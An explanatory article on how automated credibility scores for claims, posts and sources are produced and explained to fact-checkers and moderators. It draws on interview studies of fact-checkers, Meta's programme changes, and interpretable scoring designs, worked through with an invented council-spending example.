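# Explaining automated credibility scores to fact-checkers

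## What a credibility score is and who reviews it

Automated credibility scoring uses software to estimate how far readers can believe a piece of published information. The estimate is a number called a credibility score, and a higher score means more credible. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the system flags items that score below it, marking them for review or action. A reviewer, usually a fact-checker or a content moderator, then decides what to do about each flagged item. To decide well, the reviewer needs some explanation of where the score came from.

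Software can score the credibility of claims, posts, articles and whole sources. A claim is a single statement that evidence could support or contradict. A post may contain several claims, along with jokes or photographs. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) scores posts on X, formerly Twitter. *TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) scores article text on a scale from 0.1 to 1.0. For sources, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) rates web domains as low, medium or high in credibility based on the articles they publish. A score at one level is weak evidence at another, since a careful newspaper sometimes prints false claims and a disreputable site prints many true ones.

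A claim's credibility depends on the information available to the person or system judging it, so a credible claim can still be false. Researchers disagree on the vocabulary. Chandra and colleagues use "credibility" for sources, "reliability" for content and "truthfulness" for correspondence with the facts, whereas Eldifrawi and colleagues use "credibility" to mean believability. Bayiz and colleagues define a post's credibility as the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would find it not misinformative, which they acknowledge is a stipulation. Under their definition, a false rumour that 80% of raters accept has a credibility of 0.8, so a system that gives it a score of 0.8 is correct.

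A credibility model learns whatever its training labels measure, which may not be whether claims are true. To make labels for TRACE, Chandra and colleagues averaged the ratings that three media-rating services give to outlets. They then deliberately damaged some of the texts and multiplied the outlet's rating by an estimate of how much information survived. An article from an outlet rated 0.9 gets a label of 0.36 after a program swaps words for their opposites, and about 0.86 after a program duplicates some words. No step checks whether the article's claims are true, so an accurate report from a poorly rated outlet gets a low label. A reviewer who reads the resulting score as "probably false" has misread it.

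### From a post to a score

Fact-checkers in different countries work in much the same way. They choose a claim, look for evidence, settle on a verdict and write it up. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), a study based on interviews with ten fact-checking professionals, explains that automated systems copy this sequence. In an invented example, someone posts an angry paragraph about local politics, and one sentence in it says that the town council doubled its spending on consultants last year.

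The first step is claim detection, in which the system picks out statements that evidence could settle. It has to select the sentence about spending and skip the one calling the council a disgrace. Some systems also rank the detected claims by how fast they are spreading or how much harm they might do.

Evidence retrieval follows, and in this case it returns three documents:

- Evidence A is the council's accounts, which show consultancy spending rising from 2.0 to 2.6 million.
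- Evidence B is a news report saying that the spending doubled.
- Evidence C is background on the last council election and has no bearing on the claim.

Documents like C turn up because most systems retrieve with ordinary search engines. Warren and colleagues point out that these engines rank pages by relevance to the query, not by how useful the pages are for deciding whether a claim is true.

Next, a model called a verifier takes the claim and the evidence and returns a verdict with a probability. Here, A contradicts the claim because it shows a rise of 30%, whereas doubling would have taken spending to 4.0 million. B, a news report, supports the claim. The verifier gives the claim a credibility score of 0.20, and because the operator flags anything below 0.30, the claim goes to a reviewer. If the verifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies,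 about one in five claims with this score will prove true. The last step is the explanation, which should show the reviewer why the score is 0.20 even though B supports the claim.

An error at one step affects the steps after it. If the search had missed the accounts, the verifier would have seen only B and C, and even a faultless verifier would have found in favour of the claim. Retrieval errors are a practical risk. Warren and colleagues cite an evaluation in which professional journalists tried one verification tool and judged that it classified 59% of claims correctly, while only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. They also cite a review of research papers that set out to automate fact-checking, only 31% of which included any method for retrieving evidence.

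### Three kinds of scorer

A text-only classifier reads only the item itself. The scorer in TRACE is a classifier of this kind, a small language model with about a billion parameters that Chandra and colleagues trained on more than 140,000 labelled statements. They tested it on outlets absent from the training data, to guard against a model that merely memorises who published what. But the model has no access to the council's accounts. "The council doubled its spending" and "the council raised its spending by 30%" are equally calm and grammatical, and nothing in the text shows which is true. Adding retrieval to TRACE improved its fit to the labels by 8% in cases where the text itself offered little evidence. Classifiers trained on one subject also tend to do poorly on others; Eldifrawi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on political news that does poorly on health misinformation.

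An evidence-based verifier, like the one in the council case, compares the claim with documents. Its weakness is the search that finds those documents. Its great advantage for a reviewer is that the documents exist outside the model, so anyone can open the accounts and do the division.

The third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model for a rating in ordinary language. If it is given no documents, its answer depends on what it learned in training. Eldifrawi and colleagues report a 2025 audit in which two other researchers asked nine language models to rate websites by name. The models' rankings agreed closely with one another (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical order) but only moderately with those of human experts (about 0.50). Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Larger models tended to decline to rate obscure sites, and smaller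 ones made more errors. Newer models may do better, but a model that relies only on its training data will have no information about a site that appeared last month.

In practice the kinds mix. Bayiz and colleagues retrieve news articles and prompt a model to use them to label a post as misinformative or not. They then pool that label with community notes, the short corrections that users of X attach to posts and that other users rate as helpful or unhelpful. For example, if a post has one note calling it misleading, which eight people rate helpful and two unhelpful, two of the ten ratings favour the post, so its score is 0.2. If the model then labels the post as sound, and that label counts as five ratings, four for the post and one against, the score becomes 6 out of 15, or 0.4. If 1,000 people had rated the note in the same proportions, the model's label would have moved the score only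 from 0.200 to 0.203. The same score can thus be mostly a machine's opinion on one post and almost entirely a human one on another, and a reviewer who sees only the number cannot tell which.

### Where scores reach people

In newsrooms, monitoring tools detect claims in social media, news and live debates and suggest which might be worth checking. A bad score there wastes some of a journalist's time. Platforms use scores to fill review queues. Facebook's *Responding to The Guardian* (2018) describes a machine-learning system that used user reports and comments expressing disbelief to compile a list of potentially false stories. Facebook's partner fact-checkers chose freely from this list and could also rate stories that were not on it.

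A score may also take effect before anyone has looked at the item. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, which covers the programme outside the United States, the company may temporarily show a post lower in people's feeds when its technology predicts misinformation. Moderation systems can also remove content automatically, in which case an error harms the person who posted it.

Fact-checkers and moderators want different things from a score. A fact-checker publishes a verdict with reasons. On Meta's platforms, the fact-checker picks one of six ratings (False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire or True) and writes an article explaining the facts behind it (Facebook's *Hard Questions*, 2018, describes the article). Meta sets the rating guidelines but does not change the ratings, according to its *Content ratings fact-checkers use*. Meta, not the fact-checker, then labels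 the post or reduces its reach.

Moderators enforce policies, and content rarely violates one just by being false. *Community Notes*, Meta's status page for its newer programme, limits removal to misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* separates fact-check penalties from the strikes accounts receive for breaking the rules, and states that the company does not remove content just because someone fact-checked it.

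So the same flag leads to different work for fact-checkers and moderators. To check the council claim, a fact-checker would call the council, ask the reporter behind Evidence B what "doubled" referred to, and publish the answer. A moderator would look for a rule that the post breaks and most likely find none, in which case it would be correct to leave the post up, however low the score.

Fewer people may be making such decisions. In March 2026 Meta announced it would rely on more advanced AI systems for moderation. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian, quotes employees who say moderation teams have been cut by half or even two thirds. They also say the automated systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often delete posts that break no rule. The employees are unnamed and give no error rates.

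### Platform fact-checking in late 2026

Meta, then called Facebook, launched its programme with outside fact-checkers in December 2016 and announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States. The journalism institute Poynter (2025) counted ten American partners that stood to lose their contracts. It also noted that Meta's website listed similar arrangements in about 119 countries, which the announcement did not affect.

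In the United States, Community Notes has replaced the programme. Volunteers write notes on posts they find misleading, and an algorithm publishes a note once enough contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This system also uses a score, but the score applies to the note and measures agreement about its helpfulness. A published note does not reduce the post's reach.

Meta updated its status page on 9 September 2026, when it began testing Community Notes in sixteen Latin American countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela. During the test, only contributors can see the notes, and fact-checking continues. Meta says that it will move away from fact-checkers in those countries once it is confident in the product, and that nothing changes elsewhere for now. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reported that the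 International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies most of Meta's fact-checking partners, objected strongly.

Elsewhere the programme continues, but its future is uncertain. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* lists more than 90 partner organisations working in over 60 languages. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, cites media reports that the company renewed contracts for 2026 with less funding. In XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*, two Polish partners confirmed that they still work with Meta, but Meta would not comment on how long the agreements run. European regulators can also push for more fact-checking. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two companies agreed under EU pressure to fact-check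 misinformation about the border at Ceuta, where a surge in July had left nearly 100 people dead.

Whether notes can replace fact-checks is in dispute. Meta says it labels twice as many American posts a day with notes as it did under its old programme. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found a corrective note on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, against 20.5% for X. Both claims can be true, because volunteers and professionals pick different posts. The comparison relies on one agency's choices, but the posts without a corrective note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. After the November midterms, the first nationwide American vote since Meta changed programmes, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians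 — but weren’t always fact checks*, again found that volunteers behaved differently from professionals.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The explanation beside a score usually takes one of two forms, whoever the reviewer is. An attribution gives each word or piece of evidence a share of the score. A written rationale gives reasons in sentences, which a language model now generally writes. Fact-checkers have their own views on what each form should contain, but two properties matter for both. Plausibility is how well an explanation convinces a human reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what determined the model's output.

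TRACE produces the score and its explanation separately. Its scorer reads the text and produces a number, then a separate language model receives the text and the number and is told to justify the number in bullet points. When Chandra and colleagues altered the number before it reached the second model, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the reasons changed to fit the new number in 89% of cases. They interpret this as evidence that the scorer and explainer are aligned, but it is at least as good evidence that the second model will justify any number it receives, including one the scorer never gave. The bullet points may well persuade reviewers (the test did not measure that), but reviewers cannot learn from them what in the text produced the score.

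The same could happen with the council claim. Suppose the rationale beside the 0.20 reads: "The accounts show a rise of 30%, not a doubling." This is correct, and any reviewer would accept it. But the verifier might have arrived at 0.20 without using the accounts, because most claims in its training data about councils doubling their spending happened to be false. The rationale would be the same, but the verifier would also give 0.20 to a true claim that another council had doubled its spending.

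## What fact-checkers ask an explanation to contain

A fact-checker who reads "The accounts show a rise of 30%, not a doubling" will want to open the accounts. The ten fact-checking professionals whom Warren and colleagues interviewed in June and July 2024 often expressed the same wish to redo the work. The researchers advertised on mailing lists for fact-checkers and investigative journalists, on X and LinkedIn, and at an international fact-checking conference. More than 200 replies were spurious. Of the 31 people who seemed genuine, ten took part: three in Poland, one each in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India, and one working in both Ireland and the United States. The participants had between two and twelve years' experience.

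Each interview lasted about an hour. Interviewees walked through a claim they had checked recently, and the interviewer asked which tools they used at each step and what they would want a tool to tell them. Warren and colleagues then coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes. No new themes came up after the eighth interview.

All ten fact-checkers discussed the quality of evidence and how they reach a verdict. Nine raised the difficulty of explaining complicated claims to readers, and six said that the right explanation depends on the verdict. On automated tools, eight discussed evidence retrieval, eight verdict prediction, six claim detection and four the write-up. On what an explanation should do, nine mentioned describing the process, nine verifiability (being able to check the tool's evidence), nine replicability (being able to repeat the whole check) and eight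 explaining uncertainty, but only three mentioned faithfulness.

The counts include only fact-checkers who brought a subject up, so they may understate how many care about faithfulness. The interview guide had a direct question about transparency but none about whether an explanation should match what the model did. The fact-checkers who discussed faithfulness disagreed. Some would accept an explanation that was easy to pass on to readers even if it did not reflect the tool's inner workings, while an American journalist worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

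If an explanation is replicable, fact-checkers can also partly check whether it is faithful to what the system did. If a language model made up the list of search terms and sources, a reviewer who repeats the searches has a fair chance of noticing. Repeating the searches can't verify the explanation of how the system got from the evidence to the score.

Ten people are too few to rank needs, since a count of eight differs from a count of nine by only one person. All the interviews were in English, which may have kept some people away, and the findings rely on participants' descriptions of their own habits. The explanations people ask for also don't always help them. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which written explanations made laypeople better at identifying false information but did not help journalists.

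### Needs at each stage

Interviewees wanted the least explanation for claim detection. Six used tools that monitor social media or live debates, and most had given little thought to how the tools worked. A Nigerian journalist had formed his own theory of how one debate-monitoring tool worked after noticing that it picked out superlatives and sentences with figures. A bad suggestion does little harm, particularly when several tools overlap. Warren and colleagues add that such tools can bias which claims get checked, in which case a reason for each selection might help.

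An explanation should probably mention a claim's potential for harm. The 23 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) prioritized claims by their potential for harm (physical harm above all), their likelihood of spreading and the difference a fact-check might make. If a tool ranks claims by spread alone, its users need to know that.

The interviewees treated evidence retrieval as the core of the job, and they wanted to know what the tool had searched for, which sources it had checked, and why it had rated a document relevant and credible. One said she would still open every source to confirm that it supported what the tool had written.

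They also looked for primary sources, such as court documents, official statements, datasets and original footage. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news reports because the media add interpretation. A Polish director checked whether a dataset covered the right period, whether anyone had criticised its methodology and how heavily it had already been processed. Automated systems mostly retrieve secondary sources, such as news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. They also tend to judge each document separately, whereas fact-checkers compare sources with one another. In the council case, such a system would list one document against the claim and one for it, while a fact-checker would first notice that document A is the council's own record and document B is somebody's description of the spending.

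Sometimes the decisive evidence is not online, and fact-checkers contact an official or an academic. If a tool listed the evidence it could not find, they would know what to ask. Warren and colleagues consider reporting missing evidence much harder for software than for people, because the system has to detect that something is missing before it can describe it.

The verdict needs the fullest explanation, covering the evidence used, the reasoning from that evidence to the verdict, and the causes of any doubt. Percentages alone did not satisfy people. The Polish director asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Pole said that a bare figure would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a sentence that began "I'm only 70% sure because" and named a problem with a particular source. But numbers still influence people who cannot interpret them. An Indian fact-checker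 who had been about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated said a tool's confidence score made him more confident.

The amount of detail depends on the verdict too. For a false claim, fact-checkers explain how they know it is false and where it came from. A half-true claim takes longer to explain because they have to supply the missing context. When they cannot verify a claim, some drop it, while others publish all the evidence and let readers decide. Software usually produces the same type of explanation whatever the verdict.

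When fact-checkers write for the public, they try to give readers enough detail to repeat the check, including which website to open and which page to search for. Some avoid paid tools because readers could not use them. They also admit that the published account is tidier than the research, which one said "can be chaotic". So a human fact-check is not a faithful record of how its author reached the verdict either. Colleagues and editors judge it by whether the evidence holds up, which may be partly why faithfulness came up so seldom. The comparison with software is limited, because an editor can ask a colleague what really changed their mind.

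### Why, how and who

Warren and colleagues sort the requests about verdicts into three questions. One is "why", which is about how the evidence connects to the verdict. Interviewees wanted to see the exact passage in a report, or the second of video in which the speaker's lips move wrongly. A Polish fact-checker pointed out that she could show such a clip to her readers.

"How" concerns the process. One interviewee recalled a tool whose makers had explained it by linking to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she thought no journalist would understand. She wanted something closer to a colleague's account of the job, such as which person's posts the tool had searched, over what period and with which keywords. Such an account is feasible for retrieval, because software can log the searches, but much more doubtful for the verdict. The language models behind these systems do not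 reason in the steps a fact-checker would take, so an account of the verdict in those terms may be easy to follow but untrue.

"Who" covers who built the system, who pays for it and what data they trained it on. Seven of the ten said they needed this information to judge when to rely on a tool, including the sources, amount and languages of the training data. People who worked outside the dominant languages and accents had learned from experience why this matters. The Nigerian journalist found that most tools failed to understand African accents, even in English. The same information would help a reviewer of the council claim, who should trust the score less if the verifier's training data included hardly any claims about local government finance in that country.

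### The researchers' eight criteria

Two researchers, Kotonya and Toni (2020), had already drawn up their own list of eight criteria in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*. They took seven from a general set of requirements for machine-learning explanations and added impartiality, based on the literature on journalism. They then recorded whether the designs of ten explainable fact-checking systems, including one of their own, addressed each criterion, but not how well.

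| Criterion | What the explanation does | Systems addressing it, of ten | Support in the 2024 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Corrects the claim, marks its false parts or points to sources that counter it | 0 | No finding |
| Causal | Uses a causal model of how inputs lead to the output | 0 | Yes, in a weaker sense |
| Coherent | Agrees with what the user already knows, or at least with natural laws | 3 | Yes |
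| Context-full | Comes with the context needed to understand it | 10 | Yes |
| Interactive | Lets the user give feedback to the system | 2 | No finding |
| Parsimonious | Leaves out redundant text | 7 | Partly |
| Chronological | Reflects when someone made the claim and what information existed then | 0 | No finding |
| Impartial | Keeps bias in the evidence out of the explanation | 2 | Yes |

Warren and colleagues object that the list reflects developers' assumptions about what makes a good explanation. They describe the support from their interviews as limited, and the support for the causal criterion is weaker than it looks because they define "causal" differently from Kotonya and Toni. Kotonya and Toni require a full causal model, which could show, for instance, that the verdict would have changed without Evidence A. Warren and colleagues take "causal" to mean following logical reasoning.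 An explanation can meet their definition by arguing logically from the accounts to the verdict, even if the verifier ignored the accounts.

Parsimony conflicts with the need for detail. Interviewees liked explanations that were specific and quick to verify, but they also wanted every detail required to repeat the check. Warren and colleagues conclude that those details should not be sacrificed for brevity. One way to meet both needs is to show a short version first and let the reviewer open the rest.

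Warren and colleagues draw no conclusion about the three remaining criteria, though parts of the interviews bear on them. Interviewees who want to know where to look and what is missing are asking for something close to an actionable explanation. The Polish director's check that a dataset covers the right period is close to the chronological criterion, which matters a good deal for claims about relative dates such as "last year". Interactivity has the least support in the interviews. The main additions from the interviews are that explanations should be replicable and verifiable, and should account for uncertainty and gaps in the evidence.

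### Later studies and the needs of moderators

A larger set of interviews a year later found many of the same complaints. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers whose organisations operate in 41 countries. They had difficulty tracing sources, were unsure how to interpret probabilistic outputs and found that tools worked unevenly across languages. A second paper from the same interviews, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), describes their experience of fabricated citations and fluent but misleading text. A list of sources is therefore not enough unless the reviewer can open them. The interviewees also criticised Community Notes because nobody can see who writes or rates a note, or by what standards, which is the "who" question applied to people. The agreement is encouraging, but both sets of interviews drew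 on the International Fact-Checking Network, so they may share its outlook.

*From Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of German and Ukrainian fact-checkers, calls for data privacy and compliance with existing review procedures as well as the usual traceability and transparency. Its respondents complained that AI tools handle the easy cases, which take people little time anyway, and fail on the hard ones. Afromedia's *Fact-Checking* reports on research that compared interviews with the written guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations and found no fundamental discrepancy. The interviews and guidelines both stressed human responsibility and openness about the use of AI, and the interviewees also wanted a critical attitude to training data.

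Moderators need different explanations from fact-checkers because they have to decide whether a post breaks a rule. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives faster, more accurate and more consistent judgments as the main aim of explanations for moderators, and describes systems that highlight the policy clause a post may violate. Speed matters far more for moderators than in a newsroom. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on working moderators and found that they often ignored generic ones, while structured explanations cut their decision time by a modest 7.4%, which does not necessarily mean their decisions were better.

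*MoMoE* (2025) describes a Reddit moderation system whose explanations are short but still detailed. The moderator first sees a one-line summary such as "Review: Hate Speech; Low Consensus", then key points, then a trace of how each of several models voted and how confident it was. The developers checked 120 of these explanations and found that all matched the trace. This is better than a rationale written from the score alone, but the trace cannot show what in the post caused each vote.

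In harder cases, an explanation needs to do more than identify the right clause of the moderation rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also involves deliberation, appeals and interpreting a community's values in context. An explanation for a moderator therefore has to be useful to whoever hears the appeal. However, there is less evidence on moderators than on fact-checkers, and much of it concerns hate speech, where a post's wording is often enough to decide whether it breaks the rules. With misinformation, a moderator may need the fact-checker's evidence as well as the rule.

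### A specification

The table below turns these needs into requirements. The tests in the last column are suggestions based on those requirements, and a reviewer can apply them without knowing how the model works.

| Stage | What the explanation must show | Signs that something is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | The exact sentence scored, its date and the reason for selecting it | The reviewer cannot find the sentence in the post or tell which period it refers to |
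| Evidence retrieval | Search terms, sources checked, links to the relevant passages, which sources are primary, and what the search failed to find | A link does not lead to the passage, or repeating the search gives very different results |
| Verdict | How each source bears on the claim, the steps to the verdict and the specific causes of doubt | A retrieved source goes unmentioned, or a probability appears without a reason |
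| Background on the model | Who built it, and the subjects, dates and languages of its training data | The reviewer cannot tell whether the training data included the post's language and subject |
| Moderation decision | The rule at issue and the part of the post that may break it | The explanation calls the post false but cites no rule |

The one-line rationale for the council claim fails most of these tests. It gives no page in the accounts and no search terms, ignores Evidence B, and leaves the reviewer to guess why the score is 0.20 and not 0.02. A fuller version might read:

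For example, an explanation might start with the scored sentence, "The council doubled its spending on consultants last year," and note that it was posted on 12 May and selected because it is spreading quickly. It then lists the searches, which covered the council's website and a news archive for the council's name with "consultants" and "consultancy spending". The evidence against the claim is page 31 of the council's accounts, a primary source, which shows that spending rose from 2.0 to 2.6 million, or 30%. Doubling would have meant 4.0 million. The evidence for the claim is paragraph 4 of a news report, a secondary source, which states that spending doubled but gives no figures. The explanation marks a third source, background on the last election, as not relevant. It ends with the remaining doubt, which is that the news report may count agency staff, whom the accounts list elsewhere,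 and the search found no register of contracts that would settle this.

The background on the model can go behind a link, since it is the same for every claim. The verifier could still have produced 0.20 in some other way, so the specification helps the reviewer reach a sound verdict on this claim more than it helps them judge how far to trust the next score. But a fact-checker can now open page 31 and call the reporter with a precise question about agency staff.

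## Building a score from parts a reviewer can check

Even with the fuller explanation of the council claim, a reviewer can't tell how the verifier arrived at 0.20, because nothing ties the explanation to the calculation. Developers can address this in two ways. They can train whichever model predicts best and explain its scores afterwards with a separate method, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Or they can restrict the model to computing the score from parts a person can read, so that the calculation itself explains the score.

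*Improving Explainable Fact-Checking via Sentence-Level Factual Reasoning* (Vargas, Salles and colleagues, 2024) uses post-hoc explanations. A language model labels sentences from Portuguese-language news as reliable or unreliable, largely by how subjective the wording is, and two general-purpose methods then estimate which words mattered. The labels were fairly accurate, with an F1 of 0.85. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are found.) But the estimates about words come from outside the classifier and can be wrong about it, so the reviewer has reason to doubt them as well as the labels.

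### Credibility signals

A score that a reviewer can check is usually built from credibility signals, which are separately detected features of a text or source that bear on its credibility. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) reviews 175 papers, sorts the signals into nine categories and describes credibility assessment as combining them into one score.

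Fact-checkers can already try some of these detectors. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents the Verification Assistant, part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The user submits an article's address, and the tool runs five detectors over the text.

| Signal | What the detector labels | What the user sees | Reported F1 |
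|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The angles an article takes, out of nine, such as health or crime | The likeliest angles and the sentences that weighed most | 0.60 |
| Genre | Objective reporting, opinion or satire | The genre and the sentences that weighed most | 0.49 |
| Persuasion techniques | 23 techniques in six groups, such as distraction and attacks on reputation | Highlighted sentences, with the technique named on hovering | 0.24 |
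| Subjectivity | How subjective each sentence is | Highlighted sentences and a gauge for the whole text | 0.74 to 0.87, depending on the language |
| Machine-generated text | How likely it is that software wrote each sentence | Sentences in four bands and a gauge for the whole text | 0.85 for the best model |

The persuasion figure gives all 23 techniques equal weight, so rare ones pull it down, but it is still only 0.42 when every decision counts equally. A reviewer can often catch the errors by reading the highlighted sentence and checking whether it really attacks someone's reputation, for example. Reviewers can't check for machine-generated text this way, because a sentence written by software may look like any other. The framing and genre highlights come from attention scores, which are weights inside the model, but a sentence with a high weight did not necessarily change the label.

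The tool displays the signals without combining them into a score, so readers draw their own conclusions. Milner and colleagues compare the display to a nutrition label. In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checking conference, satisfaction averaged 3.56 out of 5. The survey did not measure whether the signals improved anyone's verdicts.

### Adding the signals up

The simplest way to turn signals into a score is to add them. For example, a scorer could rate Evidence B itself, the news report saying that the council's spending doubled. It gives every article the same starting log-odds, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each signal. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so log-odds of 0 mean a score of 0.50.

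| Part | Log-odds | Score without this signal |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +1.0 | |
| Unsourced figures ("doubled", paragraph 4) | −1.2 | 0.50 |
| Persuasion technique | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Source record | −0.4 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −1.2 | |

The sum, −1.2, converts to a score of 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 0.23. If the reviewer strikes out the unsourced-figures signal, the sum becomes 0 and the score 0.50. These numbers account for the sum exactly, because nothing else went into it. For an opaque model, a method such as Shapley values would have to estimate each signal's share.

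The breakdown also shows how fragile the result is. If the operator flags articles below 0.30, the same threshold it uses for claims, removing any one of the three signals lifts B above it. The flag is sound only if all three detectors are right, and one of them looks for persuasion techniques, which are hard for the Verification Assistant's detector to identify.

But the table doesn't show why a detector fired. Suppose paragraph 5 of the report attributes the doubling to a named councillor, and the detector missed this because it processes one paragraph at a time. The score would be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The table does give the reviewer something specific to check and a way to correct the score afterwards.

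A sum also can't account for one signal changing the meaning of another. Eldifrawi and colleagues give the example of a PolitiFact article that called a claim by Donald Trump about unemployment "absolutely nonsense". The phrase was a fair description because the claim was false, but it would have been loaded language if the claim had been true. A fixed deduction for loaded language would penalise the article equally in either case. The accuracy of the researchers' classifier of bias in news sources rose from 82% to 90% when they added counts of factual, mixed and misleading articles.

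A language model first labels each of a source's articles for factuality (using search results), bias, propaganda and whether the headline matches the text. The system then calculates the share of articles with each label, giving an article a weight of 1/(n + 1) if it appeared n years before the newest one. A decision tree uses these shares to rate the source low, medium or high by asking at most five yes-or-no questions about them.

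The tree matched the ratings of the service Media Bias/Fact Check for 88% of 300 sources, or 83% without the weighting for recency. It did as well with five features as with all eleven. The share of factual articles had the highest importance (0.57 out of a total of 1), followed by the share without propaganda (0.29), while page design had none. A feature can be informative and still have low importance. The share of articles with propaganda scored only 0.006, although it is one minus the share without, so the two carry identical information and the tree happened to use one of them.

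Because the parts of the score are visible, a reviewer can trace its errors. The data had five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016, so the newest carried 71% of the weight. The language model wrongly labelled that article factual, which raised the site's rating from medium to high. Fox News, which the service rates low, was rated high because the data included only one of its articles, which was factual. In the test split that Eldifrawi and colleagues examined, the tree made no mistakes on sources with eight or more articles.

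GPT-5.5, prompted with up to five articles per source, matched the service only 59% of the time. This comparison favors the tree, which had learned from the service's ratings while GPT-5.5 had not. A fairer sign of the tree's strength is its 92% result on 60 sources whose articles all appeared after the release of the language model that labelled them.

To check a score, a reviewer needs to see how its features are combined as well as the features themselves. In *Verifiable by construction*, Shupta, Radiuk and colleagues (2025) store the passage behind every feature, such as the words that made a text count as subjective. But they feed the features to a non-linear classifier and estimate each one's contribution afterwards, so a reviewer can check the inputs but not how they were combined. The features also transferred poorly between topics, with an F1 on political news of 0.73 after training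 on political news but 0.57 after training on celebrity gossip. The paper's figures need some caution, because the text reports 44% accuracy on one six-way test, while the table of right and wrong answers implies about 71%.

### Named concepts and selected passages

A builder can also use a single model with a readable intermediate stage instead of combining separate detectors. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, then computes its answer from those alone. *DF-CBM* (2026), which applies this design to deepfake images, notes that a user can correct a concept and see the answer change. For news text, the concepts might be "the figure has a named source" and "the headline matches the article". Early versions needed people to label every concept in the training data, but later ones need less labelling.

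The concept values may contain information that their names don't describe. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that when the two stages train together, the concept stage can pass on hints about the final answer. For example, a value of 0.31 for "the figure has a named source" might come to mean "probably false, local politics", while 0.34 means something else. A reviewer couldn't tell this from the two numbers. One test is to replace the final stage with one trained separately. If accuracy drops sharply, the original stages had probably adapted to each other in ways that the concept names don't describe.

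Selected passages can also serve as the readable stage. One component picks passages from the evidence, and another gives a verdict using only the claim and those passages. In the council case, the first component might pick the line on page 31 of the accounts and paragraph 4 of the news report. The reviewer would know that the article about the election had no direct influence on the verdict, but not how the second component used the passages, or whether it used them at all, since it could still base its verdict on the claim's wording alone.

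The restriction must also apply to everything that passes between the components. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) describes a model, tested on commentary about the board game Go, that can use only the part of the sequence holding the explanation to reach its verdict. However, the model computes its internal representation of the explanation with access to the whole input, so information can reach the verdict without appearing in the explanation's words. Passing only the explanation's plain text to the component that produces the verdict would prevent this.

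The same paper shows how hard it is to measure reliance on evidence. On FEVER, a standard set of claims paired with evidence, a classifier got 44% of three-way verdicts right using only the model's internal states over the evidence, against about 84% when it also used the states over the claim. Ananthula and Kumarappan take this as a sign that models rely on the claim's wording. The result may show less than that, because the evidence appears to come before the claim in their input. If so, the model computed its states over the evidence before it had processed the claim, and those states could not represent whether the evidence supports it.

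### Scoring the arguments

A reviewer who disagrees with a score may want to dispute a reason for it instead of the number itself. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a language model write arguments for and against a claim and rate the strength of each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then computes the score without further input from the model.

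Suppose a claim starts at v, with combined support s and combined attack a. Its score is v − v(a − s) if the attack is stronger and v + (1 − v)(s − a) if the support is stronger. For example, if the council claim starts at 0.5, the accounts attack it with strength 0.9 and the news report supports it with strength 0.3, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.20.

The reviewer then objects that the accounts may list agency staff elsewhere, and gives this objection a strength of 0.5. The objection attacks the argument from the accounts, whose strength falls from 0.9 to 0.45 by the same formula. This raises the claim's score to 0.425 and removes the flag. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under this formula, strengthening an argument for a claim can never lower the claim's score, and strengthening one against it can never raise it. Arguing with a chatbot offers no such guarantee. In one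 of their examples, cutting a fallacious argument's strength from 0.9 to 0.5 changed a wrong verdict of "false" to a correct "true", though a bad objection moves the score just as reliably as a good one.

The formula also treats every argument as independent. Two supporting arguments with strengths x and y combine to 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). If another outlet reprints the news report and the search finds both copies, their combined support is 0.51 instead of 0.30. This raises the claim's score to 0.305, just above the threshold, even though the reprint adds no new evidence about the council.

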